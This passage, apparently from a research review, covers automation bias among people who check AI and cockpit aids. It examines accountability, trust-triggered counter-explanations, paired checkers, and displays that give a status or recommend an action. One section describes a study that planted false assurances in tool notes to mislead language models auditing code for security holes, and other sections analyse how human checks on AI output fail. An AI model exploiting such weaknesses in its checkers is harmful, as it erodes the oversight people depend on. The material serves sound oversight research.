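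A checklist for people who check AI outputs could take either form. With one kind, a rater might open the cited source, find the passage that supports the claim, and look for anything nearby that contradicts it. With the other, software might put a green tick beside every citation it has matched to a source. The software would catch invented sources quickly and reliably, much as a sensor catches a forgotten switch, but the ticks would not show whether the source supports the claim, and a rater who saw a full column of them might not look any further.

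The AI experiments described so far didn't test a fixed checklist of either kind. The closest is the method in which an AI split a conversation into questions about gardening. It failed as Burian's example would suggest, because people answered the wrong questions. In AutoCAMS, some participants opened every reading they needed and still followed the wrong diagnosis, so a checklist that makes overseers open the source can't ensure that they notice what it shows.

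### Answering for accuracy or for speed

Unlike reminders and checklists, which tell people to check, accountability gives them a reason to. In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, 181 people worked with an imperfect automated aid. Those who expected to answer for the accuracy of their decisions, or for their overall performance, showed less automation bias, but those who expected to answer for their speed did not.

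Le and Kunz, who cite this experiment, explain that people who expect to justify themselves become more self-critical and try harder to find errors. That is why holding people accountable for accuracy helps. People who have to justify their speed, however, can best do so by following the aid immediately.

The check-or-accept calculation leads to the same conclusion. In the earlier example, an overseer who believed the aid was right 88% of the time had no reason to check, because checking carried a loss of 15 and prevented an expected loss of only 10.8. If being accountable for accuracy makes a missed error 50% worse for the overseer, checking prevents an expected loss of 16.2, and the overseer should check. But if the overseer is also accountable for speed, the loss from checking rises, and once it passes 16.2 the best choice is again to accept the output unchecked. An employer who holds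 raters accountable for both accuracy and output per hour may therefore cancel the benefit of accountability for accuracy.

Accountability imposed by researchers made no significant difference among professional pilots. However, when Mosier and colleagues looked at the results afterwards, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance, and for how they used the automation, were more likely to check it and made fewer errors. This is only a correlation, and careful pilots may simply be more inclined to describe themselves as accountable. The researchers' instructions may also have added little to what the pilots already felt, since answering for mistakes is part of their job.

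### Accountability for AI output

Le and Kunz studied accountability for checking AI in six experiments with 1,370 participants. In one, about 200 people imagined working for a marketing agency and reviewed four social media posts that an AI had written for a clothing shop. Two of the posts contained errors that a reader could find by checking the shop's instructions. One listed the shop as open around the clock, and the other offered free shipping on all orders instead of only those over $50. Some participants were told to check the posts thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. The others were told to do only a basic check that no manager would review.

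People who felt less accountable reported more complacency, and people who reported more complacency were more likely to accept the false posts, but not significantly more likely to accept the accurate ones. An experiment in which 160 retail workers reviewed an AI's summary of customer feedback had a similar result. The summary included praise for a range of colours that no customer had mentioned.

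This evidence for accountability is weaker than it seems, because the analysis relied on how accountable people said they felt, not on which instructions they had received. A conscientious person might feel accountable, report little complacency and catch more errors whatever the instructions were. Once the analysis allowed for complacency, feeling less accountable had no significant effect on whether people accepted an error. We would expect this if accountability works entirely by reducing complacency, but also if it has little effect on the final decision. For the false shipping offer, the remaining effect was in the opposite direction to the effect through complacency and twice as large, though it could have been due to chance.

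The instructions in the marketing experiment also made people feel only slightly more accountable. On a seven-point scale, the average was 6.07 in the group that had to answer to a manager and 5.63 in the other. In a later experiment with an AI-written email for a car dealer, the gap was much larger, at 6.32 against 3.56. The direct effect on accepting the email's false claim was still not significant, so the weak instructions can't be the whole explanation.

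In another of the experiments, people handled a customer's request for a refund. The link between low accountability and complacency was strongest when the procedure was complicated and people imagined having other urgent work. This fits the attention model's prediction about competing tasks.

Le and Kunz also compared people accountable for the result of their work with people accountable for following the right process. Accountability for the result weakened the link between complacency and a tendency to trust wrong output. Le and Kunz suggest that accountability for the process can create an "illusion of due diligence", in which people assume they have judged the output well because they followed the steps. If so, an employer who gives overseers a checklist and audits only whether they completed it could encourage them to follow the steps without judging the output well.

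Other evidence on accountability when people use AI is less favourable. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a study of hiring with an AI tool, where reminding users that they were responsible for the final decision did not help. A reminder is much weaker than having to justify each decision to a manager, so the result doesn't rule out stronger forms of accountability. DeepMind's accuracy bonus is harder to dismiss, because the AI's reasoning and verdict still misled raters despite it.

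Accountability seems most likely to help people who could find the error but don't bother to look. A rater who has read a convincing argument for a false claim needs some reason to doubt the claim.

### Pauses and reasons for doubt

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, gave people such a reason, but only when they seemed to trust the AI too much. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems in the following way:

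1. The person answered alone.
2. The AI gave its own answer, with a percentage for its confidence.
3. The person made a final decision.
4. The person learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

In most experiments the AI was simulated, so the researchers could control how often it was right. They counted it as over-reliance when people switched from their own answer to a wrong one from the AI, and as under-reliance when people did not switch to a right one. Both measures cover only the problems on which the person and the AI had disagreed.

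Doctors' trust clearly affected whether they accepted the AI's diagnoses. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% at other times.

Srinivasan and Thomason then changed what the AI displayed according to the latest trust rating. At 4 or below, people saw an explanation in support of the AI's answer. At 9 or 10, they saw a counter-explanation, which gave one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. In separate tests of each, the results compared with no intervention were:

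| Intervention | Error it was meant to reduce | Reduction in that error | Reduction in total inappropriate reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting explanation at low trust | Under-reliance | 13–31% | 9–38% |
| Counter-explanation at high trust | Over-reliance | 10–23% | 19–36% |

The paper's summary reports a reduction in inappropriate reliance of "up to 38%". That figure comes from showing supporting explanations to people with low trust, so it mainly reflects people accepting more right answers. For automation bias, the relevant figure is the 10–23% reduction in over-reliance. The researchers calculated "total inappropriate reliance" by adding the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance, which cover different problems, so the total is not a share of decisions.

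Counter-explanations worked less well when people saw them every time. On science questions with an overconfident AI, people with high trust did worse when they always saw counter-explanations than when they never did. Perhaps they stopped reading them, as Skitka's students may have stopped noticing the word "Verify". This suggests a warning should appear only when there is a particular reason for it. Unlike a simple prompt to look, a counter-explanation also describes what might be wrong.

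The researchers tested pauses only on the science questions. When people's trust was high, they had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer before deciding. This reduced inappropriate reliance and improved their decisions, although the pause gave them no new information. When trust was low, a ten-second "thinking" message before the AI's answer did not help. Only a pause after the answer gives people time to compare it with their own. No group had to pause on every question, so it is unclear whether the pause helped because it came when trust was high or would have helped at any time.

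The comparisons have a weakness, because they cover only moments of high or low trust, and the interventions may have affected how much people trusted the AI. The high-trust moments in the two groups might therefore have involved different kinds of people. The groups were also small, with 30 members of the public or 20 doctors in each.

In the experiment, people learned the right answer after each problem and rated their trust every time. Both would be hard to reproduce at work, where many overseers never learn the right answer. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from session records instead, using information such as the AI's recent accuracy. The best estimate had a correlation of only 0.51 with people's own ratings, and no method reliably identified moments of high trust. Trust ratings may also not be the right signal. In AutoCAMS, people's trust recovered after a failure while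 their checking stayed nearly complete, so a system that responded to trust alone would have interrupted people who were already being careful.

The results carried over to a real language model, Meta's small Llama 3.1. Over-reliance at high trust fell from 56.4% to 42.4%, and under-reliance at low trust fell from 65.1% to 44.4%. The model attempted each question ten times and gave its most common answer. The counter-explanation was the reasoning from an attempt that had reached the other answer. If all ten attempts reached the same wrong answer, there was no counter-explanation, so the person saw the wrong answer without any argument against it.

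## Tests of independent cross-checks

If an AI gives the same wrong answer every time, someone or something else has to catch the error. Safety engineers often recommend a second person to catch errors in cockpits, chemical plants and nuclear power plants. In experiments, though, pairs of people using an automated aid have often done no better than one person using it alone.

### Two people at the same screen

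Skitka's experiment with 144 students, which also tested training and the "Verify" prompt, compared 48 pairs with 48 individuals. In each pair, the student who played the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot watched for events while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Skitka told both students that they were responsible for monitoring.

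Pairs and individuals did not differ significantly on either kind of error. Across both groups, crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or about 31%. If individuals missed events at that rate and two people's misses were unrelated, pairs would have missed only about 10%. A difference that large would almost certainly have been significant with 48 crews of each kind, but a much smaller benefit from pairing might not have been.

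The evidence from professional pilots is less direct. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) write in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* that Mosier and colleagues' 2001 experiment with airline crews found no obvious benefit from teamwork. But according to Skitka, that simulation had only two-person crews, so a comparison with pilots working alone has to draw on other experiments. The simulation is good evidence that professional crews still make these errors, but weaker evidence that the second pilot adds nothing.

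Skitka had reasons to expect pairs to do better. People often perform better with others present, and the psychologist Robert Zajonc proposed that the presence of others strengthens a person's dominant response. Skitka assumed that the dominant response in her task was to watch the instruments. If the dominant response was instead to follow the message, a companion might have worsened performance.

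Social loafing was another reason to expect pairs to do worse. In a 1989 study that Skitka cites, people in groups of three thought of 75% as many uses for an object as people working alone. The groups also made more than twice as many errors when watching a screen for brief flashes.

Skitka recorded only each crew's final actions, so she could not tell whether the students in pairs had watched the gauges less. In later experiments in Berlin, researchers counted each person's checks.

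### Checking less with a partner

Cymek and colleagues had 36 people run a simulated control room in a chemical plant. The participants ordered chemicals, which took some mental arithmetic; changed the coolant by opening and closing valves; and supervised software that reported on a series of reaction chambers. Each report gave the state of a chamber and the software's planned action. Participants had to click on two hidden readings to check a report fully.

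Some participants worked alone. Others met a partner, who then sat behind a movable wall. The researchers told these participants that both partners would monitor the same reports, that neither would know what the other had caught, and that only the team's result would count.

| Who did the checking | Reports fully checked, of 144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112.28 | 78% |
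| One person with a partner | 84.56 | 59% |
| At least one of the two partners | 125.00 | 87% |

People with a partner checked significantly less than people working alone. Together, two partners covered somewhat more reports than one person, but the difference was not significant. With only about nine pairs, the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage of this size. Still, the gain was small for twice the labour, and most of it came in the first eight of the 48 minutes. After that, people working alone checked more as they gained practice, while people with partners checked slightly less.

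Partners did not seem to skip the same reports. If each checks 59% of reports and their choices are unrelated, the pair should cover about 83%, and pairs covered 87%. If each partner had checked as often as a person working alone, the pair would have covered 95% by the same calculation, so the loss in coverage came from each partner checking less.

The software never failed in this experiment, so the results show how much people checked but not whether they missed failures. In an earlier study, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013), the 46 participants checked less when they believed that a partner was monitoring the same process, and they were more likely to miss an unexpected failure. The effect was smaller among people who expected the researchers to track their individual monitoring and report it back to them. Domeinski and colleagues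 (2007) also found less checking and more missed failures. In both studies, however, people working alone checked nearly everything, so pairs had little room to do better.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments that tested more fairly whether a second person helps. When people shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation, they individually found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and pairs together did no better than individuals. When they expected individual feedback, they found about as many failures as people working alone, and pairs did better than individuals.

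A 25% loss would not usually cancel the benefit of a second person. Suppose two people each find 25% fewer failures than someone working alone, and their misses are unrelated. Together they would still find more than the lone person, unless the lone person finds at least 89% of failures. So either the people working alone were very good, or the partners tended to miss the same failures.

These results support the hypothesis that people check less when they share responsibility. An organisation that has two raters approve each AI output, but records only their joint decision, recreates the condition in which people made less effort. The results suggest an easy precaution: the organisation could record each rater's judgment separately and tell both raters how they did.

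Adding still more people may not help. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan in which loafing lowers each person's reliability by about 15% as the crew grows. In this calculation, crews of two or three still do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse.

### What independence means

For a given set of wrong outputs, two checkers are statistically independent if

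P(both miss the error) = P(first misses it) × P(second misses it).

If two checkers are independent, knowing that one missed an error doesn't make it any more likely that the other did. Engineers rely on independence when they add backup components. If each of two components fails one time in ten, and their failures are independent, both fail one time in 100.

An independent cross-check does not guarantee statistical independence. Two people in separate rooms can still find the same errors hard to spot.

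Suppose that two checkers each miss 40% of an AI's errors. If they are statistically independent, both miss 16%. Now suppose that half of the errors come with a persuasive explanation and half do not. Each checker misses 70% of the persuasive errors and 10% of the others, which is still 40% on average. But the share that both miss is now

0.5 × 0.7² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.25.

Together, the two checkers miss 25% of the errors, even though neither has influenced the other. They would miss 16% if their misses were statistically independent. Of the errors that get past both, 98% are persuasive. A third checker of the same kind would reduce the share of errors missed to 17%, compared with 6% for three checkers whose misses were independent.

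It would help more to hide the explanation from the second checker, who would then have to work from the raw data. Here is how three possible second checkers would compare:

| Second checker | Persuasive errors missed | Other errors missed | Errors that both checkers miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the explanation | 70% | 10% | 25% |
| Uses only raw data, equally accurate overall | 40% | 40% | 16% |
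| Uses only raw data, less accurate overall | 60% | 60% | 24% |

Even the checker who misses 60% of all errors, regardless of the explanation, would be slightly more useful than a better one who falls for the same explanations. These figures are invented, and real misses would rarely be so unrelated to the explanation, because an error that persuades people may also be hard to spot in the raw data.

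A second checker also raises false objections. DeepMind's unaided raters were wrong on about 29% of the difficult sentences that the AI had judged correctly. If two such raters worked independently, between them they would dispute about 49% of the AI's correct verdicts on these sentences. Somebody would then have to settle the disagreements, and if that person relies mainly on the AI's explanation, the cross-check achieves little.

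### Judging before seeing the advice

A single overseer can supply a separate judgment by deciding before the AI's answer appears. In an early test from 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tried this and other "cognitive forcing" designs, which are meant to make people think for themselves. Participants made nutrition choices with an AI's help. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues report in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026) that the designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's explanation from the start. But Buçinca's team combined the results of several designs, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed.

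Judging first doesn't fully protect people from automation bias. The medical students and pathology experts described earlier answered before seeing the AI's advice, and some still abandoned correct answers when that advice was wrong. Judging first may have helped somewhat, but neither experiment could measure this because neither had a group that saw the advice from the start.

Kokje and colleagues made that comparison with a face-matching task, in which members of the public in Germany judged whether two photographs showed the same man. An AI that was right 92.5% of the time also judged each pair. In one of their experiments, 86 people each judged 40 pairs without the AI, 40 with its verdict in view from the start, and 40 in a third condition, where they first decided alone, saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted them, and then decided again.

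The shares of decisions that Kokje and colleagues report make it possible to work out how accurate people were when the AI was right and when it was wrong:

| Judgment | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First judgment, before any advice | 89.4% | 74.4% |
| Final judgment, after seeing any contradictory verdict | 95.7% | 62.4% |
| Judgment with the verdict in view from the start | 94.0% | 71.7% |

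Overall accuracy was 93.2% when people judged first and about 92.3% when they saw the verdict from the start, not a significant difference. But contrary to its purpose, judging first made people significantly more accurate when the AI was right and significantly less accurate when it was wrong.

When the AI was wrong, about 26% of people's first judgments about the faces contained the same error. The AI then agreed with these people, so nothing prompted them to look again. In another 12% of cases, people first judged correctly but changed their answer after seeing the AI's wrong verdict. People who saw a wrong verdict from the start made only slightly more errors than people who had not yet seen any advice. Perhaps a verdict that looked odd made some of them examine the faces more closely.

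Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but can also make people reject more correct advice. In this experiment, that is true only of the cases in which people saw the advice. People who had already committed to an answer were less willing to follow the advice, and they kept their answer in 84% of the cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. But the conclusion leaves out the errors that people and the AI shared from the start.

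The AI was wrong on only about nine of the 120 pairs, so a few unusual faces could have produced much of this result. The test would be worth repeating with more AI errors and with a second look that doesn't depend on disagreement.

In their first judgments, before seeing any advice, people also made errors that were not statistically independent of the AI's. They were wrong on 10.6% of the pairs that the AI got right and on 25.6% of the pairs that it got wrong. If the errors had been unrelated, people and the AI would both have been wrong on about 0.9% of all pairs, rather than the actual 1.9%.

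The European Union requires two people to verify a biometric match separately. If both compare the same two photographs, they may both make the same error as the machine. A different kind of evidence, such as a record that the person was in another city at the time, would probably be a better check than another look at the faces.

In another of the experiments, 80 people could choose whether to see the AI's verdict. They asked for it 27% of the time, and their overall accuracy was no better than when they always saw it. They tended to follow the advice they had asked for, whether or not it was right. People who ask for advice are usually unsure, so they are less able to notice when it is wrong.

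### A second AI as the checker

A second AI is cheaper than a second person, but it may also rely too heavily on what it reads. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) studied language models that searched code for security holes using notes from a conventional analysis program. Like a human overseer, the models could check each note against the code.

The researchers planted two kinds of false note. A false assurance stated that the code contained a safety check that was actually missing, and a false alarm stated that an existing check was missing. Liu and Gao compared the effect of each with that of true notes about the same operations in the code. The results for one model, deepseek-chat, were:

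| Code and type of false note | Correct with true notes | Correct with false notes | False notes disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a security hole, false assurance | 75% | 64% | 28% |
| Repaired code, false alarm | 67% | 79% | 80% |

False alarms made the model more accurate. When a note said a check was missing, the model typically went to that part of the code, found the check and concluded the note was wrong. When a note said a check was present, the model often repeated this as fact and moved on. Liu and Gao can't rule out other explanations, but human overseers face a similar difference, because a false alarm directs them to something they can check and an assurance gives them a reason to stop looking.

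Liu and Gao then tested seven new models from four companies. False assurances swayed six of them more than false alarms did and significantly lowered four models' detection of security holes, by 13 to 19 percentage points. The exception, kimi-k2.6, called nearly all code unsafe, so neither kind of note changed its verdicts much.

Deepseek-chat could find most of the errors when asked to verify each note as a separate task, refuting 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. This resembles the weak form of automation bias, a failure to check. But false assurances may also be somewhat harder to refute than false alarms, because the model has to establish that a check is missing from every relevant place. Among 57 pairs of code samples, it refuted every false alarm in 48 pairs and every false assurance in 36.

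The researchers also tried several remedies. The one that did best on the original code brought no clear gain on new code, but another did, though only for one of two models:

| Remedy | Model | Accuracy with false assurances |
|---|---|---|
| Present assurances as claims to verify, original code | deepseek-chat | 64% → 82% |
| The same, new code | deepseek-chat | 38% → 45%, possibly chance |
| Verify notes separately and show which ones failed, new code | deepseek-chat | 54% → 66% |
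| The same, new code | qwen-plus | 78% → 84%, possibly chance |

Having the model reach a verdict before it saw the notes did little against false assurances, adding about five points in a preliminary test. It did make true notes more useful. Judging first also did not solve the problem for the people matching faces.

Verifying the notes in a separate step worked better, at least for deepseek-chat. The model first compared each note with the code, then audited the code with a list of the notes that had failed. Removing the failed notes without mentioning them helped less. The same model did both steps, so the gain came from making verification a separate task, not from a second system's judgment. The procedure therefore offers little protection against errors that the model can't recognise even when checking for them.

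A different model might detect some of those errors, but different models can share weaknesses. Liu and Gao do not report how often their models failed on the same pieces of code, so their results can't be used to calculate the joint miss rate in the independence formula. They found that models from competing companies tend to accept the same kind of false statement. Research on image recognition has also found that separately trained networks can fail on the same images, even when their designs and training data differ. Giving the networks data from different sensors reduced this overlap more but did not eliminate it.

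An organisation that wants a second AI to catch the first one's mistakes should therefore use cases with known answers to measure how often both get the same case wrong. It would also be sensible to give the second AI the original question and sources without the first AI's reasons, because two models that agree after reading the same misleading argument provide little more evidence than one.

### How good the second judge has to be

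The best-supported arrangement for human checkers comes from *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, where it restored the advantage of pairs. Two people check the raw data separately, and each expects feedback on their own performance. In that study, both still saw the automation's output. For an AI that gives persuasive reasons, the independence calculation supports going further and having one of them judge without seeing the AI's answer or explanation.

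This requires a person who can do the task unaided. Earlier experiments measured how often people missed an error with an aid and how often comparable people got the same kind of item wrong without one. Multiplying the two rates gives a rough best case for adding an unaided judge, since it assumes that the misses are independent:

| Task | Missed with the aid | Missed without the aid | Missed by both, if independent |
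|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCAMS, wrong diagnosis | 43% | 7% | 3% |
| DeepMind's difficult sentences, wrong verdict with reasoning and quotations | 55% | 38.5% | 21% |
| Xu and colleagues' low-confidence questions, main answer wrong | 75% | 81% | 61% |

In AutoCAMS, an unaided second judge could catch nearly everything the first one missed. On the questions used by Xu and colleagues, such a judge would miss most of the errors and dispute many right answers.

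Among the AI experiments, DeepMind's routing rule comes closest to using an unaided judge in this way, and it too depended on raters who were better than the AI at the sentences they received. Before relying on a second person, an employer could test candidates, without the AI's help, on a sample of questions that includes some the AI got wrong and some it got right.

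## Tests of changing what the aid shows

An employer who can't find a capable second checker can still change what the first one sees. Designers have tried cockpit aids that report a condition instead of recommending an action, and aids that show a confidence level for each case. Both changes reduced pilots' errors in at least one simulator experiment, though wrong information still did harm.

### Reporting a condition or recommending an action

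A status display shows the pilot what is happening, such as ice forming on the tail, while a command display shows what to do about it. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, explain that a command saves the crew from having to work out the right action from a diagnosis. With a status display, the pilot has to do this, and may notice in the process that the diagnosis doesn't fit.

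A status display can still be wrong. The diagnoses in AutoCAMS were status reports in this sense, and many people accepted false ones.

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, had airline pilots use different versions of a route-planning tool. In one version, pilots sketched their own routes and the computer worked out the consequences. In another, the computer also proposed a route. As noted earlier, many pilots explored fewer alternatives after the computer proposed a poor route.

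Smith, McCoy and colleagues were worried about "brittleness", a tool's tendency to fail in situations its designers did not anticipate. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, they argue that the knowledge built into such a tool is likely to be incomplete for any complex real task. People therefore have to notice what the tool has left out, and they have less reason to look when it gives them a finished route.

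Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar effect in a simulated command-and-control task, in which 18 people decided which artillery unit should engage which enemy target. Wrong advice from the aid made their choices less accurate. When the aid was usually right, its failures reduced accuracy more if it ranked or selected options than if it only listed information. When it failed more often, both kinds of support reduced accuracy.

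### A suggested route that pilots knew was wrong

Friesen, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight*, tested three navigation displays with eight helicopter pilots. All three showed a map with the next target and any storms in the way. One also suggested a route. Another shaded every turning point that would give a safe route, with ellipses to show the extra distance, and the pilot chose among them.

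The software considered only routes with one turn. In one test, the shortest route ran through a gap between two storms and needed two turns. In the other, a new storm appeared on the map, but the software ignored it.

| Display | Found the route through the gap | Best choice, both tests together |
|---|---|---|
| Map only | 8 of 8 | 14 of 16 |
| Map and suggested route | 2 of 8 | 6 of 16 |
| Map and safe turning points | 7 of 8 | 14 of 16 |

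When the new storm appeared, the suggested route ran straight through it, and the pilots could see this on the same screen. Half of them still flew around the storm on the side the suggestion favoured, which was the longer way. After Friesen and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, this result was no longer statistically significant, but the result for the gap still was.

The longer route also used more fuel. Three of the pilots with a suggested route ran out of fuel on a leg they had expected to complete, while none of those with only the map did.

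Pilots still liked the suggested route best, even when an unexpected storm had made it wrong. Friesen and colleagues think many didn't realise they had chosen badly. An organisation that let its overseers vote on which display to use could therefore end up with the most misleading one.

The display of safe turning points did not improve on the plain map, and some pilots found it hard to learn and tiring to use. The experiment is therefore evidence against showing a recommendation, but it does not support the idea that more information about the options leads to better choices.

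### Ice on the wing or the tail

*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) compared status and command displays. Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator. Ice formed on the wings in eight approaches, on the tail in eight, and not at all in four. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display showing where the ice was, and nine had a command display recommending a response. The aid was right 70% of the time.

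The location matters because the usual recoveries from the two kinds of stall are nearly opposite. A pilot lowers the nose when the wing has stalled and raises it when the tail has. Wrong information about the location can therefore lead a pilot to make the stall worse.

Bragg and colleagues, who include Sarter, report how often pilots stalled:

| Information | Stalls |
|---|---|
| No aid | 30.00% |
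| Accurate | 18.08% |
| Inaccurate | 88.89% |

This is over-reliance by the strictest test, and the harm is far larger than in the experiments with students. If these rates applied to every approach, an aid that was right 70% of the time would cause more stalls than it prevented:

0.70 × 18.08 + 0.30 × 88.89 ≈ 39%

The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to bring the rate down to the 30% seen without the aid. Skitka's experiment and the AutoCAMS experiments gave similar thresholds of around 80%. The calculation assumes that pilots would respond the same way to a more reliable aid, but they would probably trust it more, which would make its rare errors even harder to catch.

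One likely reason for such large effects is that pilots have poor raw data about ice. In a survey for the same project, 93% of the 386 pilots who responded said they detected ice mainly by looking for it. But they can't see the tail from the cockpit, and at night they can't see much of the wings. The other signs are indirect, such as shaking, a loss of airspeed or a change in how the controls feel. In this respect, pilots in icing conditions are more like fact-checkers with ambiguous sources than like Skitka's students, whose gauges were always accurate.

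Inaccurate information did more harm with command displays than with status displays, and more harm when the kind of icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues suggest that command displays may be better when a pilot must act immediately, as in a stall, and that status displays may be better when a wrong action would have severe consequences. Both conditions apply in a stall close to the ground, so this advice doesn't settle which display an aircraft should have.

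The advantage of status displays is also less certain than the harm from wrong information, because it rests on a comparison between two groups of only nine pilots.

### Confidence in each case

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, thought pilots relied on wrong advice partly because the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, which is little help in deciding whether to follow it on a particular approach. To test this, they had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches with an icing aid. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half also saw a continually updated indication of its confidence.

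Pilots with the updated information had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. A pilot who knows that the aid's advice is uncertain can treat the first response as a trial, because the aircraft's handling soon shows whether it was right. Someone who approves an AI's answer often gets no such feedback.

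The experiment shows only that confidence information helped pilots more than an overall figure did. Both groups had an aid, so the experiment can't show whether pilots with confidence information would still have done worse than unaided pilots when the aid was wrong.

### Thirty-two pilots choosing an airport

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, studied a decision that allows more time for thought. When a flight can't reach its destination, the pilots must choose another airport. Thirty-two professional pilots, each flying alone in a simulator, did this in three emergencies with one of four versions of a tablet display:

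- **Plain table:** nearby airports with their runways, weather and distance, and the fuel that would remain on arrival.
- **Recommendations:** the same table, which appeared once an emergency began, with up to three recommended airports and coloured marks on possible problems.
- **Hints:** the coloured marks without recommendations, visible throughout the flight.
- **Both:** hints during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

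In the emergency designed to test over-reliance, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The system recommended Hanover, which was close and had good ground connections. But every other flight bound for Hamburg needed somewhere to land, so Hanover was filling up, and the system didn't account for traffic. The researchers had told the pilots that the system used only the information in the table, and had encouraged them to consider other factors.

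| Display | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Rejected Hanover because of traffic | Risk of the error relative to the plain table (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 | |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 6 (0.92 to 39.18) |
| Hints | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 4 (0.56 to 28.40) |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 3 (0.39 to 23.07) |

The intervals are very wide, and the data are compatible with recommendations making the error anywhere from slightly less likely to almost 40 times as likely. Only the difference between recommendations and the plain table was statistically significant (p = 0.02), in a one-sided test for an increase that was not corrected for the three comparisons. The evidence for a gap between recommendations alone and both kinds of support is even weaker. If the two displays had the same effect, chance would produce a gap at least as large as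 the observed one about three times in ten.

The first column also overstates how well the plain table did. Two of the pilots who used it avoided Hanover for other reasons, such as Berlin being closer, and never mentioned traffic. Pilots with both kinds of support thought of the factor the system ignored as often as those with neither.

Another emergency shows why the comparison with unaided pilots matters. A passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the system recommended Casablanca. The researchers expected many participants to disagree with the system, because four pilots they had consulted beforehand preferred to stay within Europe. But 31 of the 32 participants chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight with the plain table. Most pilots evidently chose it because it was closest, though without the plain-table group the result could have looked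 like near-universal deference to the system.

### Reasoning from a recommendation or towards one

Zhang and colleagues attribute their results to the direction of the pilots' reasoning. Pilots who reason backward start from the recommended airport and look for anything against it, while those who reason forward start from the situation, work towards a choice, and can then compare it with the recommendation.

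The pilots' comments while deciding fit this account. In the Hamburg emergency, five of the eight pilots who had only recommendations considered the recommended airports, and all five chose Hanover. The two who thought of traffic had ignored the recommendations and come up with their own options. Those two may have been more independent to begin with, so the pattern doesn't prove that starting from the recommendation caused the error.

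Some pilots described the danger themselves. One found it too easy to conclude that "if it says so, then we'll take Hanover". Another compared the system to a captain who states a preference before the first officer has spoken, since the first officer then tends to agree. This pilot avoids showing colleagues a preference so that the crew gets two judgements. Some participants wanted the system to hold back its recommendation in the same way. The face-matching experiment suggests that holding back the recommendation would not be enough if the pilot and the system were likely to make the same mistake.

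Hints could also influence pilots. The system marked slightly wet runways in red, including Berlin's. Pilots with the plain table dismissed the wet runway in a few words or didn't mention it. One pilot with hints agreed that it was no problem, but said that red never looks good and that this was partly why Hanover had seemed attractive. A display can steer people without recommending anything, because someone chooses what it highlights. The same is true of an AI that selects which quotations a fact-checker sees.

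Recommendations alone did not make pilots significantly faster than hints in any of the emergencies. After the heart attack, pilots with both kinds of support decided 82 seconds sooner on average than pilots with recommendations alone, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Many of the pilots with both had already chosen Casablanca during normal flight as the place to go in an urgent case, so they only needed the recommendation to confirm their plan.

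This preparation helped less in the other emergencies. After an engine failure, pilots spent several minutes securing the engine, and by then the aircraft had moved. In the Hamburg case, most pilots had prepared for an urgent landing, not for a closed destination. People who check AI outputs could prepare similarly by reading the sources before seeing the answer, but someone who receives an unrelated claim every few minutes has little chance to do so.

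### The cost of withholding a verdict

Showing people an AI's evidence without its verdict resembles a status display, because both leave the last step to the person. It leaves more to them, though, because they must decide what a quotation implies, whereas the status display in the icing experiment already gave a conclusion about where the ice was.

In two experiments, withholding the AI's verdict made people less accurate when the AI was right and more accurate when it was wrong. In the DeepMind experiment, raters who saw only search results and quotations were about 7 percentage points less accurate when the AI was right than raters who saw quotations, reasoning and a verdict, and about 19 points more accurate when it was wrong. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people who saw passages instead of ChatGPT's explanation and verdict were 8 points less accurate when ChatGPT was right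 and 19 points more accurate when it was wrong.

If *a* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, withholding the verdict improves accuracy when

(1 − *a*) × gain when wrong > *a* × loss when right.

| Experiment | Loss when the AI is right | Gain when the AI is wrong | Withholding helps if the AI is right less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 6.7 points | 19 points | 74% of the time |
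| Si and colleagues | 8 points | 19 points | 70% of the time |

The two thresholds are close, although the second experiment was small. DeepMind's AI was right on 60.5% of the difficult sentences, so withholding its verdict on those made sense. It was right on 87.7% of all sentences. At that accuracy, showing the verdict would be better if the effects stayed the same, but they might not, since people would presumably need less help with easier sentences.

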